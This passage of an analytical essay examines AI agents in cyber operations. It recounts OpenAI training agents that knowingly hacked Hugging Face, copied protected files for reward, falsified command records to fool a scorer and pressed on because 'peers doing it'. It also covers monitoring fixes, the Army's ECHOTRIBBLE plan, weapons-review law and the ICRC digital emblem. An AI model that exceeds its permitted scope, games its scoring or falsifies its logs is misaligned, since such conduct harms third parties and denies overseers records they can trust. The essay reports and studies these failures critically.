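Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the system had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." On this view, OpenAI set a goal with poorly defined limits and the software pursued it by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, agreed that the model had not developed malicious goals. But he thought "rogue" was a fair word because its behaviour was so far from what OpenAI intended, and said that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" methods.

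Both men were quoted the day after OpenAI's first statement, and later evidence supports Hobbhahn's view. OpenAI had asked the agents to use one flaw in one program, and many of them recognised that Hugging Face was outside that request. Woodward is still right that the goal was badly set, because many of the tasks were probably impossible and the agents had little reason to stop trying.

OpenAI's technical report emphasises persistence. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model in the company's own tests, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely it was to find the board and join in. The company had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Training had also accidentally rewarded some cheating. One agent had to recreate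 a program without seeing the original, but it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward.

This explanation is convincing, but OpenAI's own timeline makes it harder to accept its description of the incident as an "outlier scenario". In the first attempt it describes, in May, an agent filling in a spreadsheet could not open some linked files and tried to get onto the internet to fetch them. A few days later, other agents in training that needed a missing scientific file left a note asking for it and searched Hugging Face with somebody's exposed credentials. Neither task was a hacking test. The scale of the July attack was unusual, but agents had been acting outside their limits for two months.

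Developers also want persistence. ExploitGym, as quoted by Willison, reports that two other models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often stopped early because they judged a flaw impossible to exploit. Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the version before it. Stopping early looks like a weakness on a test that counts only successes, but it would have protected Hugging Face in July. An armed force that chose its agents by such scores might get the ones least likely to stop.

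METR, whose investigation focuses on the agents' motives, concludes that most of them were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that the models were trying to get solutions to the test. METR had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled about 60 as mainly interested in the scoring system and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' work. METR did not check these labels closely, and the two motives overlap.

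The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Many had already worked out the flags by a shortcut, but they believed that an automated check would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents attacked a company partly to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have. Agents that misjudge the value of an attack this badly could not be trusted to assess its military advantage.

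METR also concludes that ethical concerns only rarely limited the agents' actions. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This reasoning shows both the persistence that OpenAI emphasises and the influence of other agents. METR did not investigate how training produced this behaviour or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

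### How far the evidence goes

To measure the models' full hacking ability, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous requests and without the instructions that tell its commercial products to stay within bounds. In later experiments, adding a commercial product's software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often OpenAI's commercial products would do so.

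It may be better evidence about military tools, because an armed force would also have to remove filters against hacking from a tool meant for hacking. The force could keep the instructions about staying within bounds, but OpenAI's figure does not separate their effect from that of the surrounding software.

METR's account also has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period under investigation and could remove confidential details from the report. METR says that, apart from the removals it marks, OpenAI took out nothing important to its conclusions. A more serious weakness is that agents did most of the analysis, because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, so METR warns that its examples may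 be too charitable. The main events are much more certain, because Hugging Face and OpenAI each investigated them too.

The agents also tampered with some of the evidence. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, in which an agent had falsified the record of a command. These were small trials, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless OpenAI and METR are describing different logs. Anyone investigating a wartime attack would need records that the agent could not alter.

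The incident is good evidence that agents can recognise a limit and cross it anyway. But it took place in peacetime, and OpenAI's test did not ask the agents to tell military systems from civilian ones. It is still unclear whether they would take an explicit order to spare civilians more seriously.

### Similar incidents and OpenAI's response

Other companies have had related problems. The Decoder reports, citing METR, that Anthropic has described agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documents dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. The Hugging Face investigation also mentions reports of other companies' agents setting up improvised message boards. These accounts suggest that the problem extends beyond one company's training methods, though cheating inside a test does much less harm than breaking into another company.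 In late July, OpenAI said it had found no other incident involving its own models that was as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion.

On 19 July, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found material left behind by the agents that had attacked Hugging Face and used it to regain control of the shared service. They reused the earlier agents' tools within a week, whereas outsiders seem to have made little use of Stuxnet's code.

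OpenAI shut down the test and locked away the main model. By 26 August it had begun to tighten network access from its research systems. It also required automated monitoring of the recorded reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company is training its models to stop when a task is broken, to distrust instructions from agents without authority, and to stay within their original permissions during long tasks.

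OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company improved its monitors already knowing about this incident, so the next failure may be harder to catch. Alerts also help only if people act on them, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several. On 27 June, for instance, staff traced an alert to the test and its improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop.

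The 30-minute rule addresses this by making a pause the default when staff are unsure. It might have been fast enough in July, when about eleven and a half hours passed between the first extraction of data from a Hugging Face server and the first command an agent ran on one. It would be much less useful against a destructive tool. The attackers in the Viasat case needed only 45 minutes to disconnect large numbers of modems from the network.

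### A target nobody had named

Earlier malware usually hit the wrong computers because its test for targets matched too many machines, as with CanisterWorm, or because it had no such test, as with NotPetya. In both cases, someone who read the code could have predicted which kinds of machine were in danger. Reading the agents' instructions would not have revealed that Hugging Face was in danger, because the agents chose it as a target themselves after inferring that it might hold something useful.

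When a target test fails, the program has in effect mistaken one machine for another, and better information about the target can reduce such errors. It would not have helped Hugging Face, because the agents knew whose systems they were entering. Stuxnet could not reason its way past its crude cap of three infections per USB drive, whereas the agents could treat their limits as one consideration among several, and many of them did.

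Naming the target in advance does not solve this either. OpenAI's test would fall near the most restrictive end of Saito and colleagues' five-level scale, because people had specified both the software to attack and the flaw to use. But the scale covers only what people decide at launch, and these agents later chose their own target.

Suppose an officer orders an agent to disable one server at an army depot, after lawyers have confirmed that the server is a military objective. The agent can't get in, but it discovers that a civilian software company maintains the server and probably holds the passwords. It breaks into the company's network and shuts down the systems that block it. The lawyers had no reason to consider that company or its other customers, which may include hospitals. The agent may even have noted that the company was civilian before breaking in.

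## Military plans for AI agents and the rules that apply to them

US Army Cyber Command is planning AI agents that would find targets inside adversaries' computer networks and disable them with little human oversight. The project, called ECHOTRIBBLE, became widely known in October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The law of war would govern attacks by such agents, as it governs attacks by any other means. But some rules that require officials to review weapons before use may not cover software.

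### ECHOTRIBBLE

*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), an article in The Intercept, draws on documents that the command circulated to potential contractors. The documents describe agents capable of "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". The project focuses mainly on offensive missions, and neutralising a target could mean disabling it completely or only temporarily.

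Some of the material was already public. In *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, Stanciuc (2026) found an event page and slides on the website of the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a nonprofit that runs the effort with the command's technology centre. According to the event page, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. In one example from the slides, the software starts on a laptop and produces copies of itself tailored to the other connected devices, including an iPad. The example is simplified for vendors, but sharing a network with a laptop is not evidence that an iPad serves the military.

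Press accounts differ on how far the project had got. Pearl (2026), in *Documents Reveal Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries*, placed it in the white-paper phase. Stanciuc, whose account is more up to date, reports that companies submitted 65 white papers, five companies gave presentations, and an assessment team chose one bid on 8 October. The slides show a prototype planned for about 23 November, roughly six months after the start of work. But the contract was still to come in October, so that date had probably slipped. Six months from late October would be late April 2027.

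The best description of the role left to people is in Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a blog post that summarises Biddle's article. The post says the Army could give the agents "predefined triggers" that determine what and where to attack. The agents would report back as little as possible and effectively destroy themselves when they finished.

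How much the agent chooses for itself depends on how specific the triggers are. A trigger that names one server people have already verified as a military objective would work much like Stuxnet's target test. A trigger that describes a type of system in some region would leave the agent to choose among whatever it found. The phrase "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets" fits both kinds of trigger, because it doesn't make clear whether people or the agent do the identifying.

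The emphasis on stealth also makes it harder to call off an attack. A commander who receives almost no reports from an agent may not learn that it has entered a hospital's network. Others might also reuse the software, which was a worry with Stuxnet. Self-destruction would make reuse harder, but it could also erase the record of why the agent chose a target.

### The critics' objections

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that giving autonomous AI systems a mandate to "neutralize threats" is "incredibly dangerous". Krueger founded an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, so his opposition is to be expected. But he is right that AI systems have knowingly attacked systems that were not their intended targets, as happened in the Hugging Face intrusion.

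Bot Mutiny quotes a more specific objection from Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company: "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" He imagines an enemy directing its operations from hacked computers at an American water utility. An agent hunting that enemy might go through the utility and take it down too. This is the most serious objection, because a trigger can identify the final target perfectly without limiting what the agent does to the machines on the way.

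William Marcellino, who studies military AI at the RAND Corporation, said that current public AI lacks the deep knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise a bad idea. The Hugging Face case only partly supports this claim, because many of those agents identified the attack as outside their task, and some called it unethical, but most carried on. The evidence better fits his other point, that a powerful model may pursue its goal in ways its operators did not intend if the software around it is badly built.

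Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions about how it would prevent inadvertent damage. It may have good safeguards that it prefers not to discuss, but outsiders cannot assess them.

### What officials say about human control

Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, described a more cautious practice in August 2026, saying that the command had not "turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf" (DefenseScoop, *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*). He was introducing Task Force Lexington, a group of eight to ten people who had been building agents since April for jobs such as software development and data analysis. The command was already using 17 groups of agents to search the Pentagon's own networks for intruders, and other agents played the attacker in exercises.

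Eubank said much the same in October. According to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026), people watched the agents do routine tasks, and a governance board then decided which tasks an agent could do unsupervised. Each team of agents checked in with a human team daily. Eubank also said that an agent could do in two days what took a support officer six months. At that speed, an agent would do about three months of a person's work between check-ins. The command may supervise riskier work more closely, but a daily check-in alone would give people little control over the agents.

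These statements are consistent with the ECHOTRIBBLE documents, since Eubank was describing current practice and ECHOTRIBBLE is a plan. They also show that the command treats human control as something to relax as it gains experience. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that after an exercise in April, Eubank wanted a "risk acceptance continuum" to set how much freedom agents should have in different conditions. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, suggested that the Army might accept more risk during a conflict than in peacetime.

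Both men were talking about defence, where speed is a good argument for autonomy because a person who must approve every response may be too slow to stop an automated attack. Pugh later told AFCEA, a military communications association, that agents which detect intruders might one day respond without a human operator, and acknowledged that this raises legal and policy questions. An agent that shuts down the Army's own server puts few outsiders at risk, but one that strikes back at the source of an attack may hit a civilian's hijacked computer. The treaty definition of "attack" covers violence in defence as well as offence. The Army would also be loosening its oversight in wartime, when the duty to distinguish civilian from military targets applies.

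US Cyber Command, the joint command for all the armed services, has given a firmer assurance that it "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool". Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) attributes the statement to Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, the command's chief AI officer. He considers existing military rules sufficient to protect civilian infrastructure from AI. If the command trained a model to hack an entire country, he said, "we know going in about hospitals, schools and so on".

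A list of hospitals and schools that an agent must not attack would help, but it would protect only the places on it. It would probably omit the commercial data centre that keeps a hospital's records, or a clinic that opened last month. Letting the agent attack anything not on the list would also reverse the law's approach, which requires attackers to establish that a target is military.

US policy favours faster adoption. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* reports that the March 2026 cyber strategy promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" to expand both network defence and disruption. In September, *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that officials had previewed a separate Pentagon strategy that emphasised offensive operations and AI adoption. Other states have published much less about any such plans. The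 Chinese state-sponsored campaign that used Claude suggests that others would try to use AI agents even if the United States did not publicise its plans.

### Which software counts as a weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers have to consider the weapon's normal and expected uses, but not every possible misuse. A state that modifies a weapon in a way that changes its function must review the weapon again.

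The United States has not ratified the Protocol, and lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 binds states outside it. The ICRC argues that every state must review its weapons anyway, because all states have a duty to ensure respect for the law of war. The dispute has little practical importance for the United States, since Pentagon policy requires legal review of weapons. But the Pentagon's Law of War Manual says that not all cyber capabilities are weapons, and it leaves the details to each service's regulations. A 2011 Air Force instruction, for example, required lawyers to review software meant to disrupt or destroy an adversary's systems, but not software meant solely to access a system and collect data.

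States have no agreed definition of a cyber weapon. One reasonable approach is to count any software designed or used to carry out an attack. Whether an agent needs review under Article 36 then depends on which cyber operations are attacks, which is still disputed. ECHOTRIBBLE might disable some targets only temporarily. A state that counts an operation as an attack only if it causes physical damage could decide that an agent limited to temporary effects is not a weapon and needs no review, even if the agent could take a city's tax office offline for a week.

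Agents also combine functions that the rules separate. It makes sense to exempt a program that can only copy data from review, but an agent might collect data for a month and then, on new instructions, delete the system it was watching. The language model inside it may have started as an office product that nobody would call a weapon. Reviewers would therefore need to assess the model, tools and instructions together, and repeat the review when someone gives the agent a new tool.

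Few states have publicly reviewed cyber capabilities at all, so it is hard to know how their lawyers deal with any of this.

### Directive 3000.09 and the Geneva talks

The Pentagon has a separate policy for autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The 2023 edition, like the 2012 original, expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. Unless a later revision has removed the exclusion, an armed drone that selected its own targets could need this approval, while an ECHOTRIBBLE agent that did the same would not. The agent's users would still have to obey the law of war.

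International rules may eventually help. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade but, according to Just Security, have not reached a binding agreement. The United States and Russia have both resisted one.

It is also unclear whether any rules from the talks would cover software. The talks are held under a convention on conventional weapons and have mostly concerned machines such as drones. An earlier draft described an autonomous weapon as a weapon combined with technology that lets it select and engage a target without human intervention. Malware that wrecks a turbine could fit that description, but an agent that deletes files would fit only if governments agreed that such software is a weapon.

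Campaigners originally wanted "meaningful human control" over every individual attack. Delegates to the talks gradually moved towards "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which lets the amount of supervision vary with the system and its surroundings. This suits cyber operations better than a single standard would, since a wiper on one isolated server and an agent moving freely through a telephone network need very different supervision. The flexible standard also gives states more room to decide that little supervision is appropriate.

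### Judgements that go out of date

Existing law may fill some of these gaps through due diligence, which is a duty to make every reasonable effort to prevent a harm. A state can breach this duty through carelessness, and can meet it even if the harm occurs. In war, this standard applies to the duty to ensure respect for the law, to weapons reviews and to the precautions required of attackers and defenders.

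The argument for applying it to self-directing tools starts from the fact that they cannot reliably judge how much doubt is too much or how much civilian harm would be excessive. For a fixed target, a commander can make these judgements before launch by verifying the target and weighing the expected harm, so the software only has to carry out the decision. But the decision is based on the facts at the time, so it becomes less reliable as the setting changes.

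Suppose every server on a target list is correctly identified as military at the start, and each has a 1 per cent chance per day of passing to civilian use. About 3 per cent of the list will be out of date after three days, and about 26 per cent after 30 days. Natanz changed slowly enough for judgements made in advance to stay correct, but rented servers in a war might change too quickly.

The amount of human control should therefore depend on the tool and the situation. Software that follows fixed instructions in a stable setting needs less supervision than an AI agent that adapts to what it finds. A defensive agent that strikes back at an unexpected attacker needs a person involved throughout, because nobody could have verified the target beforehand. Due diligence would also require other measures, several of which are harder to carry out with AI agents.

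| Stage | Measures | Difficulty with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Legal review with technical experts; training for commanders and operators | The model may change after the review |
| Planning | Mapping the target and the civilian networks around it; checking the results against other intelligence | Operators may trust the agent's findings too readily |
| Design | Time limits, limits on learning, a minimum level of accuracy before acting | Accuracy in tests may not carry over to an enemy network |
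| Attack | A person who can suspend or cancel it | The agent may be out of contact |
| Supply to another state | Monitoring use and stopping support after violations | The recipient can keep or copy the software |
| Defence against such attacks | Separating military from civilian networks; backups and warnings | Many systems serve both |

ECHOTRIBBLE's requirements conflict with the most important of these measures, because a person can't continuously supervise an agent that hardly communicates. The Army might reply that the law requires only feasible precautions, meaning those that are practicable given humanitarian and military needs, and that contact with an agent inside an isolated network is not feasible.

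That reply is incomplete, because attackers must also take precautions when they choose their weapon. An officer who picks a tool that nobody can recall has to explain why a more controllable one would not do. Sometimes there will be a good reason, such as when an unsupervised agent might kill fewer people than bombing a building, the only other way to disable the air-defence computer inside. Due diligence can't settle such cases in general. It also leaves the choice of measures to each state, so outsiders would find it hard to prove that a state had done too little.

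### Could agents be more precise?

There is a serious case that AI would improve distinction, since an agent can read a machine's files and infer who uses it. It could also check a target again just before acting, in case the earlier judgement is out of date. If an army unit had moved out since the commander approved the attack, a test like Stuxnet's would still pass, but an agent might notice the new tenant's patient records.

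More information could also reduce harm because an agent might discover that a civilian system depends on its target, and wait or choose a milder effect. An article in Just Security describes small AI models that could sit on compromised machines and sort data there, like "forward-deployed analysts". The article is about espionage, but the same ability could help an attacker verify a target inside a network that people can't easily reach. DeepLocker, a demonstration program by IBM Research, already uses AI to pick out a chosen victim, staying inactive until it recognises a particular face, voice or location.

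But DeepLocker identifies a person or place that somebody has already selected, and recognising a general's face is much easier than working out whether a server supports the general's army. No published test shows that agents can do the harder task better than human analysts. Existing tests give some reason for doubt, because models handled conflicting evidence badly, and the small models that could run inside an isolated network were the worst at following the law.

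Better information also helps only if the agent acts on it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face entered its systems despite having information that identified the owner. An agent with detailed information about a hospital's network might treat the network as a useful route to its target.

Gathering the information can itself harm civilians. To learn that a clinic relies on a military server, an agent may have to enter the clinic's network, and a mistake there could disrupt the clinic before any attack begins. An agent that investigates more thoroughly may therefore expose more civilians to intrusion, even if it eventually damages fewer of their systems.

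Agents could also be more precise than human operators and still do more total harm, because they could attack more targets. Suppose human operators choose 20 targets and get 10 per cent of them wrong, hitting two civilian systems. Agents that get only 2 per cent wrong would hit 20 civilian systems if they attacked 1,000 targets. A shortage of skilled operators now limits cyber campaigns, and Just Security expects agents to remove that limit. The same shortage helped limit Russia's wiper attacks in 2022.

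The case for precision is therefore most convincing for a single important target that people have already chosen, where an agent could recheck the facts before acting. It is much weaker for an agent that looks for its own targets across a country.

### What a review can certify

The ICRC holds that reviewers must be able to understand an autonomous weapon well enough to anticipate what it will do in normal use. Two legal scholars, Tattersall and Copeland, have proposed a nine-step review that starts with how the software works, including how far it can adapt and how it interacts with its operators, before turning to the legal prohibitions. That order is sensible for software, but the first step is difficult with a language model because nobody can tell from its code what it will do.

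Reviewers can run the agent many times instead and count its failures. Suppose they run it 300 times and it never attacks a civilian system. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would pass that test about one time in 20. If the Army then launched 1,000 such agents, it should expect about ten unlawful strikes. These figures assume that the test resembles the war, which it may not, because an enemy will try to mislead the agents and agents may behave differently if they recognise a test.

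The agents may also change after the review. Eubank said in August that when one of his agents makes a mistake, people teach it the right way and it "re-trains itself". US Cyber Command is building systems that let operators switch between models from different companies and countries. With either practice, a review of last month's agent may be of little use in judging this month's. Training can also have unintended effects, as OpenAI found when it accidentally rewarded cheating, so training that slightly improves one skill might also make an agent more willing to leave its authorised scope.

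Under a strict approach, each new model or round of training would count as a modification that might change the weapon's function. Lawyers could not fully review every version of an agent retrained every week, so they would have to rely on automated tests for minor changes and save full reviews for larger ones. Someone would have to decide which changes were minor before knowing their effects.

Just Security proposes that senior executive officials authorise high-risk offensive operations by highly autonomous agents, with a written risk assessment, much as they do for covert action. This would at least make a named official responsible for using a particular agent in a particular operation, but that official would not have verified individual targets that the agent chose after launch.

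Reviewers can be most confident about limits that ordinary code enforces from outside the model, such as an expiry date. These limits work the same way every time, and replacing the model need not affect them. But an expiry date doesn't help an agent distinguish a barracks from a clinic. For that, the agent would have to rely on the model, the part whose behaviour reviewers are least able to guarantee.

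## The digital emblem: marking systems that must not be attacked

An attacker's software could recognise a hospital's computers more easily if they carried a protective mark. Armies have relied on such marks since 1864, when states adopted the red cross as a sign of protection for medical services. A pilot can see a red cross on a roof, but nothing comparable is in general use for servers. The ICRC wants to create a machine-readable equivalent, the digital emblem, for the computers, data and online services of medical units and certain humanitarian organisations.

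The emblem would show attackers that a system already has special protection under the law of war. It would not add legal protection or block an intruder. *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*, by ICRC advisers D'Cunha and Vignati (2026), explains that warring parties must "respect and protect" medical services, which rules out interfering with their work as well as attacking them. The disputes over what counts as an attack and whether data is an object therefore matter much less for hospitals. On this view, deleting patient records would be unlawful even for a state that does not treat data as an object.

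A digital emblem would mainly help attackers who want to obey the law but have made a mistake. *Digitalizing the Red Cross, Red Crescent and Red Crystal Emblems* (Rodenhäuser, Vignati and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical state writing self-spreading malware against the software its enemy uses to manage military supplies. While scouting, the state's operators find the same software on systems with a digital emblem, which turn out to belong to a hospital. The commander then tells the programmers to make the malware spare marked systems.

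### Choosing a design

Rodenhäuser and colleagues were reporting on an ICRC study with Johns Hopkins University, ETH Zurich and the University of Bonn. The ICRC and the Australian Red Cross also consulted 44 experts from 16 countries, including former cyber operators and people who run medical computer systems. Most expected the benefits to outweigh the risks, though some thought the opposite. The study compared four designs:

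| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A special file on each machine | Easy to install | Visible only from inside the network, and easy to fake |
| A special ending for internet names | Covers a whole organisation at once | Some central body must decide who gets a name |
| A reserved range of network addresses | Can mark data in transit | One address may serve both protected and unprotected users |
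| Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM) | Others can vouch for the mark | Some ways of distributing it are hard to set up |

The ICRC settled on ADEM after nearly four years of consultations, according to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. An ADEM emblem is a digitally signed statement that a particular system is protected. Anyone can sign such a statement about their own computers, so the signature alone proves little. An organisation can link the statement to its public identity, and a government or another authority can endorse it.

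Attackers decide for themselves whose endorsements to trust. An army might disregard one from the enemy's government but accept one from an international body that both sides respect. No central authority would control the emblem, just as none controls the red cross. This matters when one side is an armed group, which may also run hospitals and could hardly depend on the government it is fighting for permission to mark them.

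### Checking without being noticed

An attacker must also be able to check for an emblem without being detected. If checking alerted the owner, anyone could use an emblem to detect attackers, and attackers would stop looking for it. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, therefore requires checks on protective emblems to be undetectable.

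This also makes it harder to hold attackers to account. A hospital might be able to prove that its emblem was available when an attack happened, but not that the attacker saw it. A commander could claim that the software never found the emblem. This would be a poor excuse for failing to check, since Fainchtein and colleagues say armed forces must look for emblems before acting against a system. But it could make a war crime harder to prove, because the crime of attacking people or objects that display the emblem requires intent. The attacker's software could record what it detected, but the attacker would have little reason to hand that record over.

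Protected organisations must be able to remove the emblem too. A clinic may want to hide if the enemy is deliberately attacking hospitals, and an emblem on a field hospital's server might reveal a nearby army unit. Fainchtein and colleagues required that nobody be able to tell after removal that the emblem was ever there. Rodenhäuser and colleagues expected less, warning that others may have recorded it. Their warning seems justified, because it would be hard to stop somebody from copying a list of marked systems every day.

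A clinic that erases every trace of its emblem will also struggle to prove that it was displaying one on the day of an attack.

### Crossed Swords and the second phase

NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn tried out ADEM during Crossed Swords 2025, an exercise in offensive and defensive cyber operations. The exercise ran from 27 October to 7 November with 240 participants from about 45 countries, according to Hoover's *Maryland National Guard participates in Crossed Swords 25 with Estonian partners*. It was a good setting because the emblem depends on people who carry out attacks. Slides published by CIOR (2025), a confederation of reserve officers, only list ADEM among the exercise's innovations, and no detailed results seem to be public. It is therefore unclear whether the participants noticed the emblems or changed their plans because of them.

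On 9 July 2026 the ICRC presented a prototype in Geneva and launched the project's second phase. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that several national Red Cross societies had already tested the prototype and that further testing and refinement will take several years. Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* lists what still needs testing in real conditions, including whether organisations can deploy the emblem and others can find and verify it. Microsoft supports the project, so it is unlikely to overstate how much work remains.

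The cost is also unknown. Stéphane Duguin, who runs a Geneva foundation that works on cyber threats to humanitarian organisations, told Swissinfo that some organisations may lack the money or skills to adopt the emblem. The 2022 experts wanted something that staff could maintain with minimal resources, because a clinic in a war zone may have old computers and nobody trained to look after them. ADEM's signatures and endorsements make it more trustworthy than a simple file, but probably harder for such a clinic to manage.

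### False marks on military systems

An army could put a hospital's emblem on its own command server. ADEM makes forgery difficult, and its designers can limit the damage from a stolen signing key by tying the key to the hospital's network addresses. But *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) points out that a state could cheat without forgery by routing traffic from its unprotected machines through a device with a genuine emblem. A valid signature shows who vouched for a system, but it doesn't prove that they were honest or that nobody has misused the system since.

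Supporters of the emblem reply that the physical red cross has the same problem and has survived occasional misuse for more than 160 years. This is reasonable, but digital misuse may be harder to expose. Witnesses can photograph a red cross on an ammunition store. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) notes that if a drone spares a target because of a digital emblem, its operators may never hear about it, and even if they do, they may not be able to find out whether the target deserved protection. The same would be true of an AI agent designed to report back as little as possible, as the US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE agents would be.

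The more reliably a military's systems spare anything that looks protected, the more an enemy gains by imitating protection. The legal scholars White, Kwik and Velenczei call this a "compliance paradox" in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). In their example, a convoy of unmanned vehicles broadcasts medical signals, the defender's AI holds fire, and the convoy then releases attack drones that kill people.

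Additional Protocol I prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by inviting and then betraying their trust in legal protection. The treaty's definition involves leading an adversary "to believe" something, and software arguably has no beliefs. White and colleagues argue that the ban should still apply if the software responds to the false signal as the law requires. This seems right, since otherwise states would have a reason to build weapons that ignore signs of protection.

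They also warn that an attacker's AI could be fooled without any emblem, for example by network traffic that resembles a humanitarian organisation's. This strengthens the case for ADEM, because imitating a hospital's traffic is probably much easier than forging a signature that a trusted authority has endorsed.

### When the mark contradicts the intelligence

Suppose an attack tool reaches a server that matches its description of an enemy command post but has a valid hospital emblem. Either the intelligence is wrong or somebody is misusing the emblem. Soldiers face a similar problem when they suspect that an ambulance is carrying weapons.

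When a system carries the emblem but other evidence suggests it is military, the likelier explanation depends partly on how common misuse of the emblem is. Imagine that a tool examines 1,000 marked systems, of which 990 are medical and 10 are military systems with false marks. Using other evidence, the tool correctly identifies all 10 as military but also misidentifies 2 per cent of the medical systems as military. The emblem and the other evidence then conflict for about 30 systems, about 20 of which are medical. An attacker who ignored the emblem in every such conflict would mostly hit medical systems.

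If 200 of the 1,000 marks were false, the same tool would find about 216 contradictions, and only 16 would involve medical systems. Attackers would then be tempted to ignore the emblem, which would leave the 800 systems entitled to it without its protection.

The law does not settle every case in which an emblem is misused. A false emblem gives a command post no protection, because protection depends on a system's function. But attackers must verify their targets and, in many cases of doubt, presume that an object is civilian. Under Additional Protocol I, a genuine civilian medical unit used for hostile acts keeps its protection until a warning has gone unheeded. A tool working alone inside an isolated network can't give that warning or consult a lawyer. Its users would have to decide before launch what it should do, and the cautious choice would sometimes spare a real command post.

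### Leading criminals to hospitals

The 2022 experts' most prominent worry was that emblems would help malicious attackers find their victims. An attacker could write a program that uses the mark to target hospitals instead of sparing them. Malware authors have already used country settings both to spare computers and to choose which ones to attack, in Conficker and CanisterWorm.

Rodenhäuser and colleagues reply that skilled attackers can already identify hospitals easily, so most of the extra danger would come from less skilled ones. This is plausible for an attack on one large, well-known hospital, but less so for attacks on small clinics or on thousands of organisations at once, where a standard mark could save even a skilled attacker a lot of work.

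Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Swissinfo that some people in 1864 might have feared the red cross would draw fire onto ambulances, but "the opposite proved true". Armies in 1864, however, had wounded soldiers of their own and could expect the enemy to spare them in return, an incentive that a ransomware gang on another continent lacks. Gisel said of the digital emblem that "time will tell". Organisations that judge the danger too great can leave the emblem off, though that may mean doing without it in the wars where it is most needed.

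### Defensive agents that pose as the Red Cross

Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese argue in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) that AI agents that defend military networks and learn by trial and error might misuse protected symbols without anyone telling them to. Kwik is one of the three scholars who described the compliance paradox, and Wiese runs a defence technology company.

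Suppose an army rewards such an agent for reducing the number of successful attacks and lets it create decoys, a common defensive technique. If its data show that attackers hit Red Cross systems less often, the agent could learn that making the army's network look like the Red Cross's keeps law-abiding attackers away. It could learn this without any programmer suggesting it, and the operators might not know about the disguise.

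Kwik and Wiese do not report any case of an agent impersonating the Red Cross, but the possibility is now easier to believe because some of OpenAI's agents have falsified records without being asked to. A language model might, however, recognise that such impersonation is wrong, much as one of those agents vetoed an email as social engineering. An agent trained only on network data would have no reason to treat posing as the Red Cross differently from any other disguise.

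The deception could be unlawful even though nobody intended it. It may not count as perfidy, because perfidy requires an intent to betray the enemy's trust, and a purely defensive disguise may injure nobody. But a separate rule bans improper use of the red cross and other recognised emblems, and Price (2020) describes that ban as absolute. Similarly, soldiers who use a flag of truce only to delay the enemy break the equivalent rule for that flag, even if no one is hurt. Kwik and Wiese conclude that it makes no difference whether the operators foresaw the misuse, or whether it fooled a person or a machine.

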